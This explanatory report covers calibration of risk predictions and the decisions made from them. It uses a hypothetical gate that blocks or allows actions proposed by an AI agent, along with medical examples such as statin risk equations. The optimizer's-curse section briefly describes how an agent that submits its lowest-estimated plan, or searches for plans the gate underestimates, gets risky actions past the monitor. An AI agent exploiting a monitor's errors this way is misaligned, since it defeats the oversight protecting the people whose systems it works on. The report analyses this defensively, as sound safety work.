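# Acting on predicted risk: why automated safety decisions need predictions that are unbiased for each choice

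## Risk predictions and the decisions made from them

A risk prediction estimates the probability of harm in a given case, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent, that a patient with a swollen leg has a blood clot, or that a command proposed by an AI agent will delete someone's files. Many automated systems make these predictions and act on them, often without human review. They decline the payment or block the command when the estimated probability is high enough, and otherwise let it through.

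A probability is more useful for making decisions than a label alone. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a model that reads eye scans. A doctor would probably treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease differently from one with a 30% chance, but a model that only sorted scans into "diseased" and "healthy" would label both patients healthy. The probability helps only if it is right, and "right" could mean several things, some much easier to satisfy than others.

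The decision problem consists of a case (one payment, one patient, one command), a predicted risk *p* for that case, a set of actions the system can take, and a loss for each combination of action and outcome. Losses can include more than money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness. The usual rule is to calculate each action's expected loss, using *p* as the probability of harm, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The literature calls this the "best response" to the prediction, which means acting as if the prediction were correct.

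### From losses to a threshold

Picture a gate between an AI agent and the computers it works on. The agent proposes an action, and the gate either allows it or blocks it. Blocking costs 1, because work stops and somebody has to take a look. Allowing a harmless action costs nothing, and allowing a harmful one costs 20. The expected losses are:

- Block: 1 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1
- Allow: 20 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 20*p*

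Blocking has the lower expected loss when 20*p* exceeds 1, so the decision threshold is *p* = 0.05, or 5%. The gate should block an action with a predicted risk of 10%, even though the action is nine times as likely to be harmless as harmful, because allowing it has an expected loss of 2, compared with 1 for blocking it.

Blocking has a loss of 1 whether or not the action would have been harmful. Entering 0 for blocking a harmful action because it was the correct decision would be a mistake, since the losses for a decision should differ only where its consequences do. Elkan makes this argument about bank loans. Once a bank refuses an applicant, it has the same amount of money whether or not that person would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal must be equal.

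For any choice between two actions of this sort, the threshold is

$$t = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

where *a* is the extra loss from blocking a harmless action rather than allowing it, and *b* the extra loss from allowing a harmful action rather than blocking it. For the gate *a* is 1 and *b* is 20 − 1 = 19, which gives 1/20 again. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical prediction models, derives the same formula for the choice of whether to treat a patient. One can also run it backwards, from a threshold to the losses behind it. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not below that, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy; the example comes from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. People who find it hard to put a price on a missed cancer may find the threshold easier to name.

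The threshold can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank 20 dollars because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank 20 dollars because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a 100-dollar purchase when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a 1,000-dollar purchase when it is above about 4%. The gate can use one threshold for all actions because its losses are the same for each.

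### One gate, 10,000 actions

Suppose the gate receives 10,000 proposed actions, and that its predictions take only three values. The table sets those predictions beside the share of actions in each group that would do harm if allowed. (Suppose for now that somebody can find this out even for the blocked ones.)

| Group | Actions | Predicted risk | Actual rate of harm | Predicted harms | Actual harms | Gate's choice |
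|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 1% | 1% | 60 | 60 | allow |
| B | 3,000 | 4% | 8% | 120 | 240 | allow |
| C | 1,000 | 30% | 18% | 300 | 180 | block |
| All | 10,000 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 480 | 480 | |

The gate predicts 480 harmful actions in total, which matches the actual number. Its predictions are therefore unbiased overall, meaning that the average predicted risk over all cases equals the actual rate of harm. But the gate predicts 120 too few harmful actions in group B and 120 too many in group C. These errors cancel in the total, so a check of the totals alone would miss them.

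Overall unbiasedness is a weak property. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call it "calibration-in-the-large" and rank it lowest of four levels of calibration for medical risk models. They add that checking it on the data used to build the model is uninformative, because the average predicted risk will match the observed rate there anyway.

Calibration is a stricter condition. A predictor is calibrated if, for every risk *v* that it predicts, harm occurs in a fraction *v* of the cases given that prediction. The gate is not calibrated, because group A meets this condition but the other two groups do not.

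Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, defines calibration relative to a set of cases: the predictions for the set should add up to the number of events that occur in it. Applying this requirement to the set of all cases gives overall unbiasedness. Applying it to each set of cases that share a prediction gives calibration in the usual sense, and grouping the cases by the action the system takes gives decision-conditioned unbiasedness.

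Calibration matters for decisions because it justifies acting on the prediction as if it were correct. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, prove that if predictions are calibrated, a decision maker who sees only the prediction cannot do better than this rule, whatever the actions and losses. For example, all cases with a predicted risk of 7% look identical to the decision maker, so any fixed rule gives them all the same action. Because the predictions are calibrated, harm occurs in 7% of these cases, so the action with the lowest expected loss at 7% also has the lowest actual average loss across the group. The same holds for every other predicted value. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that if the rule is optimal for every possible set of actions and losses, the predictions must be calibrated. A gate with one fixed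 set of losses only needs the rule to be optimal for those losses, so a guarantee weaker than calibration may be enough.

Real predictors are never perfectly calibrated, so people want a number for how far off they are. The most common is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the actual rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

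$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{actual rate}_b - \text{average prediction}_b\bigr|$$

With one bin per group, the gate's ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. Groups B and C each contribute half, although the predicted risk is too low for one and too high for the other.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. With only two bins, below and above one half, all 10,000 of the gate's predictions fall in the lower bin, where the mean prediction and the observed rate are both 4.8%, so the ECE is zero. In a finite sample, even a perfect predictor rarely has an ECE of zero. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, drew 5,000 outcomes from known probabilities, scored those same probabilities as predictions, and measured an ECE of 0.013 with ten bins and 0.019 with twenty.

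Computing ECE without bins creates a different problem, because a tiny change in the predictions can change the ECE greatly. Gopalan and Hu illustrate this with two equally common cases, one always harmful and the other never harmful. A predictor that gives both 50% is calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Changing the predictions to 50.1% for the harmful case and 49.9% for the harmless one raises the ECE to 0.499, though the new predictions are, if anything, slightly better. ECE is worth measuring, but its size alone doesn't prove whether decisions based on the predictions are good or bad.

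### Putting cases in order is not enough

A predictor can also be good at scoring harmful cases higher than harmless ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. AUC is 1 for perfect ordering and 0.5 for guessing.

The gate's AUC is about 0.78. Replacing its predictions with the actual rates, 1%, 8% and 18%, would not change the AUC, because the gate already ranks the three groups correctly. But it allows all 3,000 actions in group B because it predicts a 4% risk, below the 5% threshold, when the actual risk is 8%. The threshold comes from comparing 20*p* with 1, and 20*p* is the expected loss only if *p* is the actual rate of harm. A score that only ranks cases correctly therefore can't be reliably compared with the threshold.

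Baygin and colleagues isolate this effect by distorting their 5,000 known probabilities in two ways, first pulling them towards 0.5 and then pushing them towards 0 and 1. All three versions have an AUC of 0.825 and an accuracy of 0.769 at a cut-off of 0.5, because the distortion leaves 0.5 where it is. The difference does show up in the ECE, which is 0.106 and 0.094 for the distorted versions. It is large at low thresholds, where a case with a true risk of 5% would get a prediction of about 19% in the first distorted version and about 0.3% in the second. Safety decisions mostly involve low thresholds, since the harm is usually much worse than the precaution, so accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 gives little assurance that the predictions are suitable for them.

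Real models with nearly equal AUCs can lead to very different decisions. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison, on two million British patients, of two models that predict cardiovascular disease over ten years. The AUC was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. Choosing by AUC alone would slightly favor NICE Framingham, which was the wrong choice because it overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

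An alternative to correcting the probabilities is to keep the ranking and move the cut-off, which works in some cases. Elkan recommends it for naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of model that tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For the gate, any cut-off between 1% and 4% would block groups B and C and allow A, which are the right decisions given their actual rates. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that the right cut-off does exactly as well as correcting the probabilities, as long as the actual rate never falls as the score rises. They also point out that moving the cut-off saves no work, because finding the right one takes the same knowledge of actual rates as the correction does.

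In another exercise, Baygin and colleagues penalised a missed case 20 times as heavily as a false alarm and did not penalise correct decisions. With correct probabilities, the best threshold would be 1/21, or about 0.048, but the threshold that minimised the total penalty on their validation data was 0.353. The scores were evidently not correct probabilities, and anyone who used the 1/21 threshold would have raised far too many alarms.

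A cut-off found this way is also tuned to one set of losses. If the loss from a harmful action fell from 20 to 10, the gate's threshold would rise to 10% and group B, at 8%, would be worth allowing, but a cut-off hand-tuned to 2% would still block it. With calibrated predictions, one only has to recompute the threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that when the losses are fixed, a score has to be correct only at the threshold; on either side of it, the score only has to put cases in the right order.

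Rudner and Toner explain that training typically rewards a model for accurate outputs, not for calibrated probabilities, so there is no particular reason to expect a score of 99.9% to be more reliable than one of 95%.

### Averages over cases

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters issue probabilities every day and find out the next day whether it rained. In 1982 the statistician Dawid gave the standard description in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*: in the long run, it should rain on 30% of the days for which a forecaster says 30%. Citing earlier work by Murphy and Winkler, he reported that experienced forecasters mostly achieve this. He also proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns the outcomes along the way, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. A forecaster's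 confidence is therefore no evidence of calibration, which has to be checked against the outcomes.

Even a good calibration record may not show that a forecaster understands the weather. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster who picks forecasts partly at random can get the predicted and actual frequencies as close as desired on any sequence, even one designed to make the forecasts fail, without knowing anything about weather. The randomness is necessary, because without it the forecasts would always be badly off if it rained whenever the forecast was below one half and stayed dry otherwise.

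Calibration does not imply skill. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), rain falls every other day. One forecaster predicts 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, another predicts 50% every day, and both are perfectly calibrated. Similarly, a predictor that gave all 10,000 actions a risk of 4.8% would be calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Since 4.8% is below the threshold, the gate would allow every action, including those in group C.

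Calibration also doesn't establish the risk of any single action. The gate correctly predicts that 1% of the actions in group A are harmful. Each of the 6,000 actions might carry a small risk, or 60 might be certain to do damage and the other 5,940 safe. The predictions and the count of harms would be the same in both cases.

In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five kinds of model to data from the same 6,087 people with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a clot in the leg. Three of the models had the same AUC, 0.84; two of those were well calibrated and the third nearly so. For one patient, the three models gave risks of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, two below the 2% threshold for that diagnosis and one above it. Observing whether this patient had a clot could not show which of the three risks was right.

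## How errors in predicted risk become wrong decisions

An error in predicted risk changes a decision only if the predicted and actual risks are on opposite sides of the decision threshold. The gate's largest error is in group C, but it doesn't change the decision because the predicted 30% and the actual 18% are both above the 5% threshold. The error in group B is a third as large, but the predicted risk is below the threshold and the actual risk is above it, so the gate wrongly allows those actions.

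The table gives the losses, at 20 for each harmful action the gate allows and 1 for each action it blocks.

| Group | Gate's choice | Loss implied by the predictions | Actual loss | Loss with correct risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | allow | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| B | allow | 2,400 | 4,800 | 3,000 (block) |
| C | block | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All | | 4,600 | 7,000 | 5,200 |

When a case ends up on the wrong side of the threshold, the extra loss is on average

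$$(a+b)\,|q-t|$$

where *q* is the actual rate of harm, *t* is the threshold, and *a* and *b* are the two extra losses that determine it. For group B this is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 per action, or 1,800 in total. The predicted risk does not appear in the formula, so the loss would be the same if the gate had predicted 4.9% for group B, or zero. Gopalan and Hu derive the same pattern for decisions in general. One consequence is that mistakes close to the threshold are cheap. If the actual rate were 5.1% and the predicted risk 4.9%, wrongly allowing an action would cost only 0.02.

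Which errors matter also depends on the losses. If the loss from a harmful action were 4 instead of 20, the threshold would be 25%. The error in group B would then cause no loss, but the error in group C would make the gate block those 1,000 actions, for a loss of 1,000 instead of the 720 from allowing them.

### Worse choices and unforeseen losses

When predictions are calibrated, it is optimal to act on them as if they were correct. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call this guarantee "no regrets" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. Calibration also guarantees what they call "no surprises", meaning that the average loss equals the loss that the predictions imply.

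The gate provides neither. It loses 7,000, which is 1,800 more than it would lose with correct risks, because it makes worse choices. The loss is also 2,400 more than its own predictions imply, an excess that nobody relying on those predictions would have foreseen. The two differences compare the same loss with different baselines, so they should not be added.

A wrong decision and an unforeseen loss can each occur without the other. If 3% of the actions in group A were harmful instead of the predicted 1%, allowing them would still be right, but the 120 additional harms would bring an unforeseen loss of 2,400. If only 3% of the actions in group C were harmful, blocking them would bring the predicted loss of 1,000, while allowing them would bring a loss of 600. The gate would lose 400 more than necessary, but its recorded losses would match the predictions.

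Unforeseen losses matter because people use predicted risks to decide whether to run the agent at all, as well as which actions to allow or block. If the agent's work on these 10,000 actions were worth 6,000, the owner would expect a profit of 1,400 based on the predictions but would lose 1,000.

### The error among allowed cases

All of the gate's unforeseen loss comes from the actions it allows, since blocking costs 1 whatever the risk. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, give an identity for exactly these cases. (System One models are fast models that return a score instead of text.) In this report's terms,

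$$\text{harm rate among allowed cases} = \text{their average predicted risk} + \text{their average error}$$

where the error is the actual rate of harm minus the predicted risk. The proof is short. Among cases with the same prediction, the actual rate is by definition the prediction plus the error, and averaging over all the allowed cases preserves the sum.

The gate allows 9,000 actions, of which 300 (3.33%) are harmful. The average predicted risk for the allowed actions was 2%, or 180 expected harms. The predictions were therefore too low by 120 harms, an average of 1.33 percentage points per action.

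The left-hand side of the identity is the false omission rate, the share of harmful cases among those the system let through. If the predictions are calibrated, their average error is zero, and since every allowed case has a predicted risk below the threshold, the false omission rate must be below it too. Uncalibrated scores don't guarantee this, and in Messoudi and Mansar's tests, cut-offs that relied on this guarantee exceeded the permitted rate 42% of the time. A low false omission rate also doesn't mean that the individual decisions are right. The gate's rate of 3.33% is below its 5% threshold only because it averages group B, where the rate is 8%, with 6,000 safer actions in group A.

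ECE can be low over all cases even when the error among the allowed ones is large. Consider a stricter gate that allows only 500 of 10,000 actions. It predicts a 2% risk for those 500 when 22% are harmful, and its predictions for the other 9,500 are exactly right. Its ECE is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, which most people would consider excellent, yet it allows eleven times as many harmful actions as it predicts. This is why Messoudi and Mansar's bound on the error has the share of allowed cases in the denominator. A low overall ECE therefore provides the least assurance about the most cautious systems, which allow the fewest cases.

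Messoudi and Mansar illustrate the point with two versions of a small model that decides which retrieved documents to discard as irrelevant. On documents from StackOverflow, a programming forum, the original version had a lower ECE than a fine-tuned version (0.051 against 0.16). But the original ranked documents much worse (an AUC of 0.599 against 0.81), and with a cut-off of 15% it discarded nothing. This is better evidence that a useless model can have a low ECE than that a low ECE can hide errors in the allowed set, but the second point follows from the identity and doesn't need an experiment.

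### Choosing the option that looks safest

Many systems choose the option with the lowest predicted risk. An option may have a low estimate because it is safe or because chance error made the estimate too low, and choosing the lowest estimate selects for both. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option is on average worse than its estimate, even if the estimate for every option is unbiased.

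Suppose an agent drafts ten plans, each with a true risk of 5%, and a model estimates each risk. The estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 3.5%, which is 1.54 standard deviations below the true risk. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the 1.54 figure from Smith and Winkler's paper. The gap would be 0.56 standard deviations with two plans and 0.85 with three.

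Ben-Haim also gives a short proof, restated here for risks. The chosen plan is the one with the lowest estimated risk. Its estimate is no higher than the truly safest plan's estimate, and its true risk is no lower, so its estimate minus its true risk cannot exceed the same difference for the safest plan. The safest plan's difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. On average, therefore, the chosen plan's estimate is either correct or too low.

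When all ten plans carry the same risk, choosing the one with the lowest estimate does no harm beyond making the estimate misleading, unless the gate compares that estimate with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5% and each plan has a true risk of 6%, so the gate should block all of them. A single plan would get an estimate below 5% about 16% of the time. If the agent drafts ten and submits the one with the lowest estimate, the gate allows it about 82% of the time. The result could be even worse if the agent searched for plans whose risk the gate underestimates.

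The effect shrinks when the options differ more in true risk. With three plans whose true risks are 4%, 5% and 6%, and the same one-point errors, the system picks the safest plan 73% of the time and underestimates the chosen plan's risk by 0.54 points on average. With true risks of 3%, 5% and 7%, it picks the safest plan 92% of the time, and the average underestimate falls to 0.21 points. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. A simulation error had made the original underestimates too small, at 0.22 and 0.05 points.

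Selection also adds less bias when the plans' estimates share errors. Suppose two plans are equally risky, each estimate is equally likely to be one point too low or one point too high, and the plan with the lower estimate is chosen. The chosen plan's estimate is too low 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always coincide, in which case selection adds no bias. The chosen plan's estimate still contains any error that all the plans share.

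Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with prior knowledge, then choosing the option with the lowest resulting average, or posterior mean. This avoids the optimizer's curse because posterior means are unbiased given the estimates, whereas ordinary unbiased estimates are right on average for a given true risk, which nobody knows when choosing. Since the choice depends only on the estimates, picking the lowest posterior mean uses no information that the posterior means don't already take into account.

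Suppose the true risks of plans vary around 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. The posterior mean for each plan is then halfway between its estimate and 5%. If the plan with the lowest of ten estimates is chosen, its estimate averages about 2.8%. Its posterior mean averages about 3.9%, which is also its average true risk.

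If all the estimates are equally reliable, this adjustment corrects the stated risk without changing the ranking, but if some are more reliable than others, it can change which plan is chosen. With the same plans, an estimate of 3% with a typical error of two percentage points becomes 4.6%, while an estimate of 3.5% with a typical error of half a percentage point becomes 3.8%, so the second plan is the safer choice.

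The Bayesian remedy assumes that the prior and the error sizes are correct. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions should come from, and readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post that recommends the remedy, raised the same objection. A prior that makes plans look safer than they are would produce posterior mean risks that are too low, for the chosen plan and the rest.

The problem is common in published research. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that used data to design better decision rules. All but two estimated the new rule's benefit with a model fitted to data instead of measuring it. It found that this method can report gains of around 60% when the true gain is zero. The gains reported in the literature were between 22% and 75%. Those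 gains may be real, but the method would have produced similar numbers if they weren't. Someone who evaluated the gate by its own predictions would make a related mistake, reporting a saving of 5,400 compared with blocking everything when the actual saving is 3,000.

### The most that anyone could lose

Because the gate's losses are known, one can calculate how much loss its errors cause. The developer of a general-purpose predictor, however, may not know what losses its users face. In 2024, Hu and Wu proposed measuring a predictor's error by the most that any user could lose by trusting it, which they called the Calibration Decision Loss (CDL).

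To calculate it, take any decision task, meaning a set of actions and a payoff between 0 and 1 for each combination of action and outcome. Find the average payoff from acting on the predictions as if they were correct. Then find the best average payoff that any rule for turning those same predictions into actions could achieve. The difference is what trust costs in that task, and the CDL is its largest possible value over all tasks:

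$$\mathrm{CDL}=\sup_{u}\Bigl(\max_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[u(\sigma(p),y)]-\mathbb{E}[u(\sigma_u(p),y)]\Bigr)$$

Here *u* is the payoff function, *y* the outcome, *σ* any rule from predictions to actions, and *σ<sub>u</sub>* the rule that treats the predictions as correct. The payoff is limited because otherwise scaling up all the payoffs could make the CDL arbitrarily large.

The gate's worse choices add 1,800 to its total loss over 10,000 actions, or 0.18 per action. Dividing by 20 to fit the scale from 0 to 1 gives 0.009. Other users could lose more with the same predictions. The loss is largest for a user whose threshold is just below 30%, because that user wrongly blocks group C. This largest loss is the CDL, which is about 0.017.

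Gopalan and Hu show how the CDL relates to the ECE, here calculated without bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2 \le \mathrm{CDL} \le 2\,\mathrm{ECE}$$

For an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02, the calibration decision loss (CDL) could be anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.04, and there are examples close to both ends. In one, a predictor gives every case a risk of 50% when the actual rate is 52%. A user who has to guess each outcome, and guesses "no harm" at 50%, is right 48% of the time instead of 52%, a loss of 0.04, because all the errors fall on the same side of the same threshold.

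In the other example, the predictions are spread evenly from 2% to 100%, and each is 2 points too high. The predicted and actual risks fall on opposite sides of any given threshold in only about 2% of cases, and the mistake in those cases is small, so the CDL is about 0.0004. The predictions still overstate the overall rate of harm by 2 points. A small CDL means that nobody loses much through worse choices, but the predicted risks can be further off than the CDL suggests.

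Estimating the CDL from data is much harder than defining it. Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite number of labelled cases is enough in general, even for a rough estimate. This is because the CDL compares the user with *any* rule. A predictor might give every case a slightly different number close to 50%, with harm always following some of these numbers and never following the others. A rule that separated the two groups of numbers would make perfect decisions, so the CDL would be large. But a sample in which no number appears twice would look just like one from a calibrated predictor.

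The obvious response is to compare the user only with reasonable rules. Gopalan and colleagues show that this works for rules that adjust the predictions without reversing their order, because estimation then needs only a modest sample and an efficient algorithm. It also works for adjustments that reverse the order a limited number of times. Requiring only that the adjustments be smooth, so that similar predictions stay similar, does not help, even though smoothness makes other measures of calibration easy to estimate. Actions change abruptly at a threshold, so tiny, smooth adjustments that move predictions back and forth across it can produce an arbitrarily complicated rule.

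The order-preserving version also has a simple upper bound. For every range of predictions, the average error is multiplied by the share of cases in that range. No user can gain more from an order-preserving adjustment than twice the largest result, ignoring the sign. For the gate, the allowed actions, with predictions from 0 to 5%, give the largest result. They make up 0.9 of cases and have an average error of 1.33 percentage points, so the result is 0.012 and the bound is 0.024.

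*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces the first calibration measure that both bounds the losses of any decision maker and can be estimated from a sample at close to the best possible rate. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, that also provides a guarantee for decisions and can be estimated reliably from finite samples.

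### Replacing a probability with a label

A system can also make wrong decisions from correct probabilities if it throws them away before calculating the risk. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, describe how this happens in medicine. An AI model estimates the probability of each possible diagnosis but passes on only the most likely one. The next step looks up the risk for patients with that diagnosis.

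Their main example, with hypothetical numbers, is a patient with chest discomfort:

| Diagnosis | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | 10% |
| Aortic dissection | 4% | 50% |

The most likely diagnosis is reflux, which has a risk of 0.1%. Weighting each risk by the probability of its diagnosis gives 5.57%, more than fifty times as much. Aortic dissection has a probability of only 4% but accounts for 2 of the 5.57 percentage points.

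Humpherys and Jones separate two errors. First, the label discards information, as in the eye-scan example. Second, the lookup uses the wrong group of patients. Patients the model labels as having reflux die more often than patients who actually have it, because the labeled group includes patients whose dissections the model missed. A system that receives only labels can fix the second error by measuring how often harm occurs among patients with each label, but it cannot recover the information the label discarded.

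The gate would also do worse if it received only the most likely label for each action instead of a probability. No predicted risk in the example exceeds 50%, so every label would be "harmless". The gate would allow all 10,000 actions and lose 9,600, compared with 7,000 when it uses the biased probabilities.

Using a label does not always change the decision. Humpherys and Jones prove that it can't when the gap between the label's risk and the threshold is larger than the combined probability of the other states times the largest difference between their risks and the label's. In their mammogram example, a model assigns a 70% probability to "probably benign", with a 1% risk of cancer, and 30% to a more suspicious category with a 6% risk. The weighted risk is 2.5%, above the 2% ceiling for "probably benign" findings. The label's risk could be off by as much as 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, more than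 the 1 point between it and the ceiling. If the probability of "probably benign" were 90%, the limit would be 0.5 points, and using the label would not change the decision.

The weighted average assumes that the probabilities are right for the patient and that the risk within each diagnosis does not depend on anything else the model knows about that patient. If a patient with reflux is also very frail, the 0.1% in the table is wrong for that patient. Humpherys and Jones acknowledge that in such cases the weighted average can be worse than a well-chosen label.

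A partial list of diagnoses is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose an insurer pays for a scan if the 30-day risk is at least 2%, and the request for the chest patient lists only the two benign diagnoses. Rescaling their probabilities to add up to 100% gives a risk of 0.1%, so the insurer refuses. If the request also includes the total probability of the unlisted diagnoses, 30%, and the range of their risks, 10% to 50%, the total risk must be between 3.1% and 15.1%. The insurer can then approve the scan without knowing what those diagnoses are.

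## What biased risk estimates have cost in medicine and finance

The damage from real biased predictions is harder to measure than the gate's losses, which the example fixes in advance, and other mistakes usually contribute to it. Researchers have separated some of the causes in the cases of the equations US doctors used to predict heart disease, credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008, and an algorithm that selected patients for extra care.

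### Heart risk and statins

Statins lower cholesterol, and with it the risk of a heart attack or stroke. From 2013, US guidelines based statin recommendations partly on each patient's predicted risk over the next ten years, with a threshold of 7.5%. Doctors calculated this risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which use age, sex, race, smoking and other factors.

*An analysis of calibration and discrimination among multiple cardiovascular risk scores* (DeFilippis, Young and colleagues, 2015) tested five risk scores on people without heart disease. Four of the scores, including the new US one, overestimated risk by 25% to 115%. Neither drugs nor surgery accounted for the gap, even though patients who start taking statins after the prediction have fewer heart attacks. The study may have missed some heart attacks and strokes, which would make the overestimation look larger than it was.

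*Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment for atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease* found that the equations overestimated risk by 22% to 48% in a set of research cohorts. Among patients of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, the overestimates ranged from 68% for White women to 125% for Black men. They were still as high as 106% when secondary diagnoses were counted to catch heart attacks that the main analysis might have missed. The overestimation was an error in the predicted probabilities rather than in how the equations ranked patients. Recalibration brought the average prediction closer to the observed rate in every group except White women, but it did not change the C-index, a version of the AUC for events over time that measures ranking. The C-index was between 0.65 and 0.74, so the equations also ranked patients only moderately well.

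A large overestimate does not always change many decisions. *Performance of the Pooled Cohort Equations to Estimate Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk by Body Mass Index*, which pooled eight studies with 37,311 adults, found that the predictions were more accurate near the treatment thresholds than for the people at highest risk. Those people, like the actions in the gate's group C, would be above the threshold even without the overestimate. Among US veterans, however, the error affected many decisions. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs Health Care System* compared the equations with a model fitted to the veterans' own records, using a five-year threshold of 3.75%. The equations placed 211,237 of 1,136,161 White men (18.6%) above the threshold when the local model placed them below it. The share was 13.6% for Black men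 and about 4% to 5% for women.

In 2023 the American Heart Association published the PREVENT equations as replacements, which draw on larger and more recent datasets, include kidney function and leave out race. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) found that PREVENT outperformed the old equations among 361,778 patients, both overall and within racial and ethnic groups (*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations Among Disaggregated Racial and Ethnic Subgroups*).

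The PREVENT equations also give much lower risks than the old ones. Diao, Shi and colleagues applied both sets of equations to a national survey in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (2024). The average ten-year risk was 9.0% with the old equations and 4.6% with PREVENT. If doctors switched equations and kept the 7.5% threshold, the number of adults taking statins or advised to take them would fall from 81.8 million to 67.5 million.

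### Net benefit

Whether 14.3 million fewer people should be on that list depends on the losses from treating and not treating them. Medical researchers often compare prediction models by their *net benefit*, which credits a model for each person it rightly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for each person it selects unnecessarily:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

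A true positive is a person selected for treatment who would otherwise have had the event, and *t* is the decision threshold. The last factor is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. At the gate's 5% threshold it is 1/19, so 19 unnecessary blocks cancel out the benefit of stopping one harmful action.

The gate blocks 180 harmful actions and 820 harmless ones. After the penalty for blocking harmless actions, its net benefit is 137 harmful actions stopped per 10,000. The net benefit would be zero if the gate blocked nothing, −21 if it blocked everything, and 232 if it acted on the correct risks.

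A model beats treating nobody if the event rate among the people it selects is above the threshold, and it beats treating everybody if the rate among those it leaves out is below the threshold. Van Calster and Vickers showed in 2015 that biased predictions can make a model fail either test, and *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* explains how. Overestimation adds low-risk people to the treated group, and if they bring its event rate below the threshold, treating nobody would be better. This is most likely when the threshold is higher than the event rate in the whole population. Underestimation leaves high-risk people untreated, and if it brings the event rate among the untreated above the threshold, treating everybody would be better. In a small sample, a model can also fail a test by chance.

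Some researchers call miscalibration "clinically harmful" only if it makes a model worse than these two simple policies. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues object in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that a model can beat both policies and still lose a lot through miscalibration. The gate, for example, beats both policies, with event rates of 18% and 3.33% on either side of a 5% threshold, yet it loses 95 of a possible 232 through its errors.

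Data from Diao and colleagues allow a rough test of the old heart equations. About 19.3 million adults who were not taking statins qualified for them because the old equations put their risk at 7.5% or more. PREVENT still puts about 5.0 million of them in that range, with a median risk of 9.4%. It gives the other 14.3 million a median risk of 5.3%, compared with 10.4% under the old equations. The average across the whole group is therefore roughly 6.4%. If PREVENT is right and 7.5% is the correct threshold, offering statins to all 19.3 million is worse than offering them to none.

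But the 7.5% threshold was probably too high. Diao and colleagues estimate that switching equations without changing the thresholds could cause 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years, a figure that includes the effect of fewer people qualifying for blood pressure drugs. According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a summary of the current US guideline, trials show that the benefits of statins outweigh the harms at ten-year event rates of 3% and above. The old equations overestimated risk, which partly made up for the high threshold.

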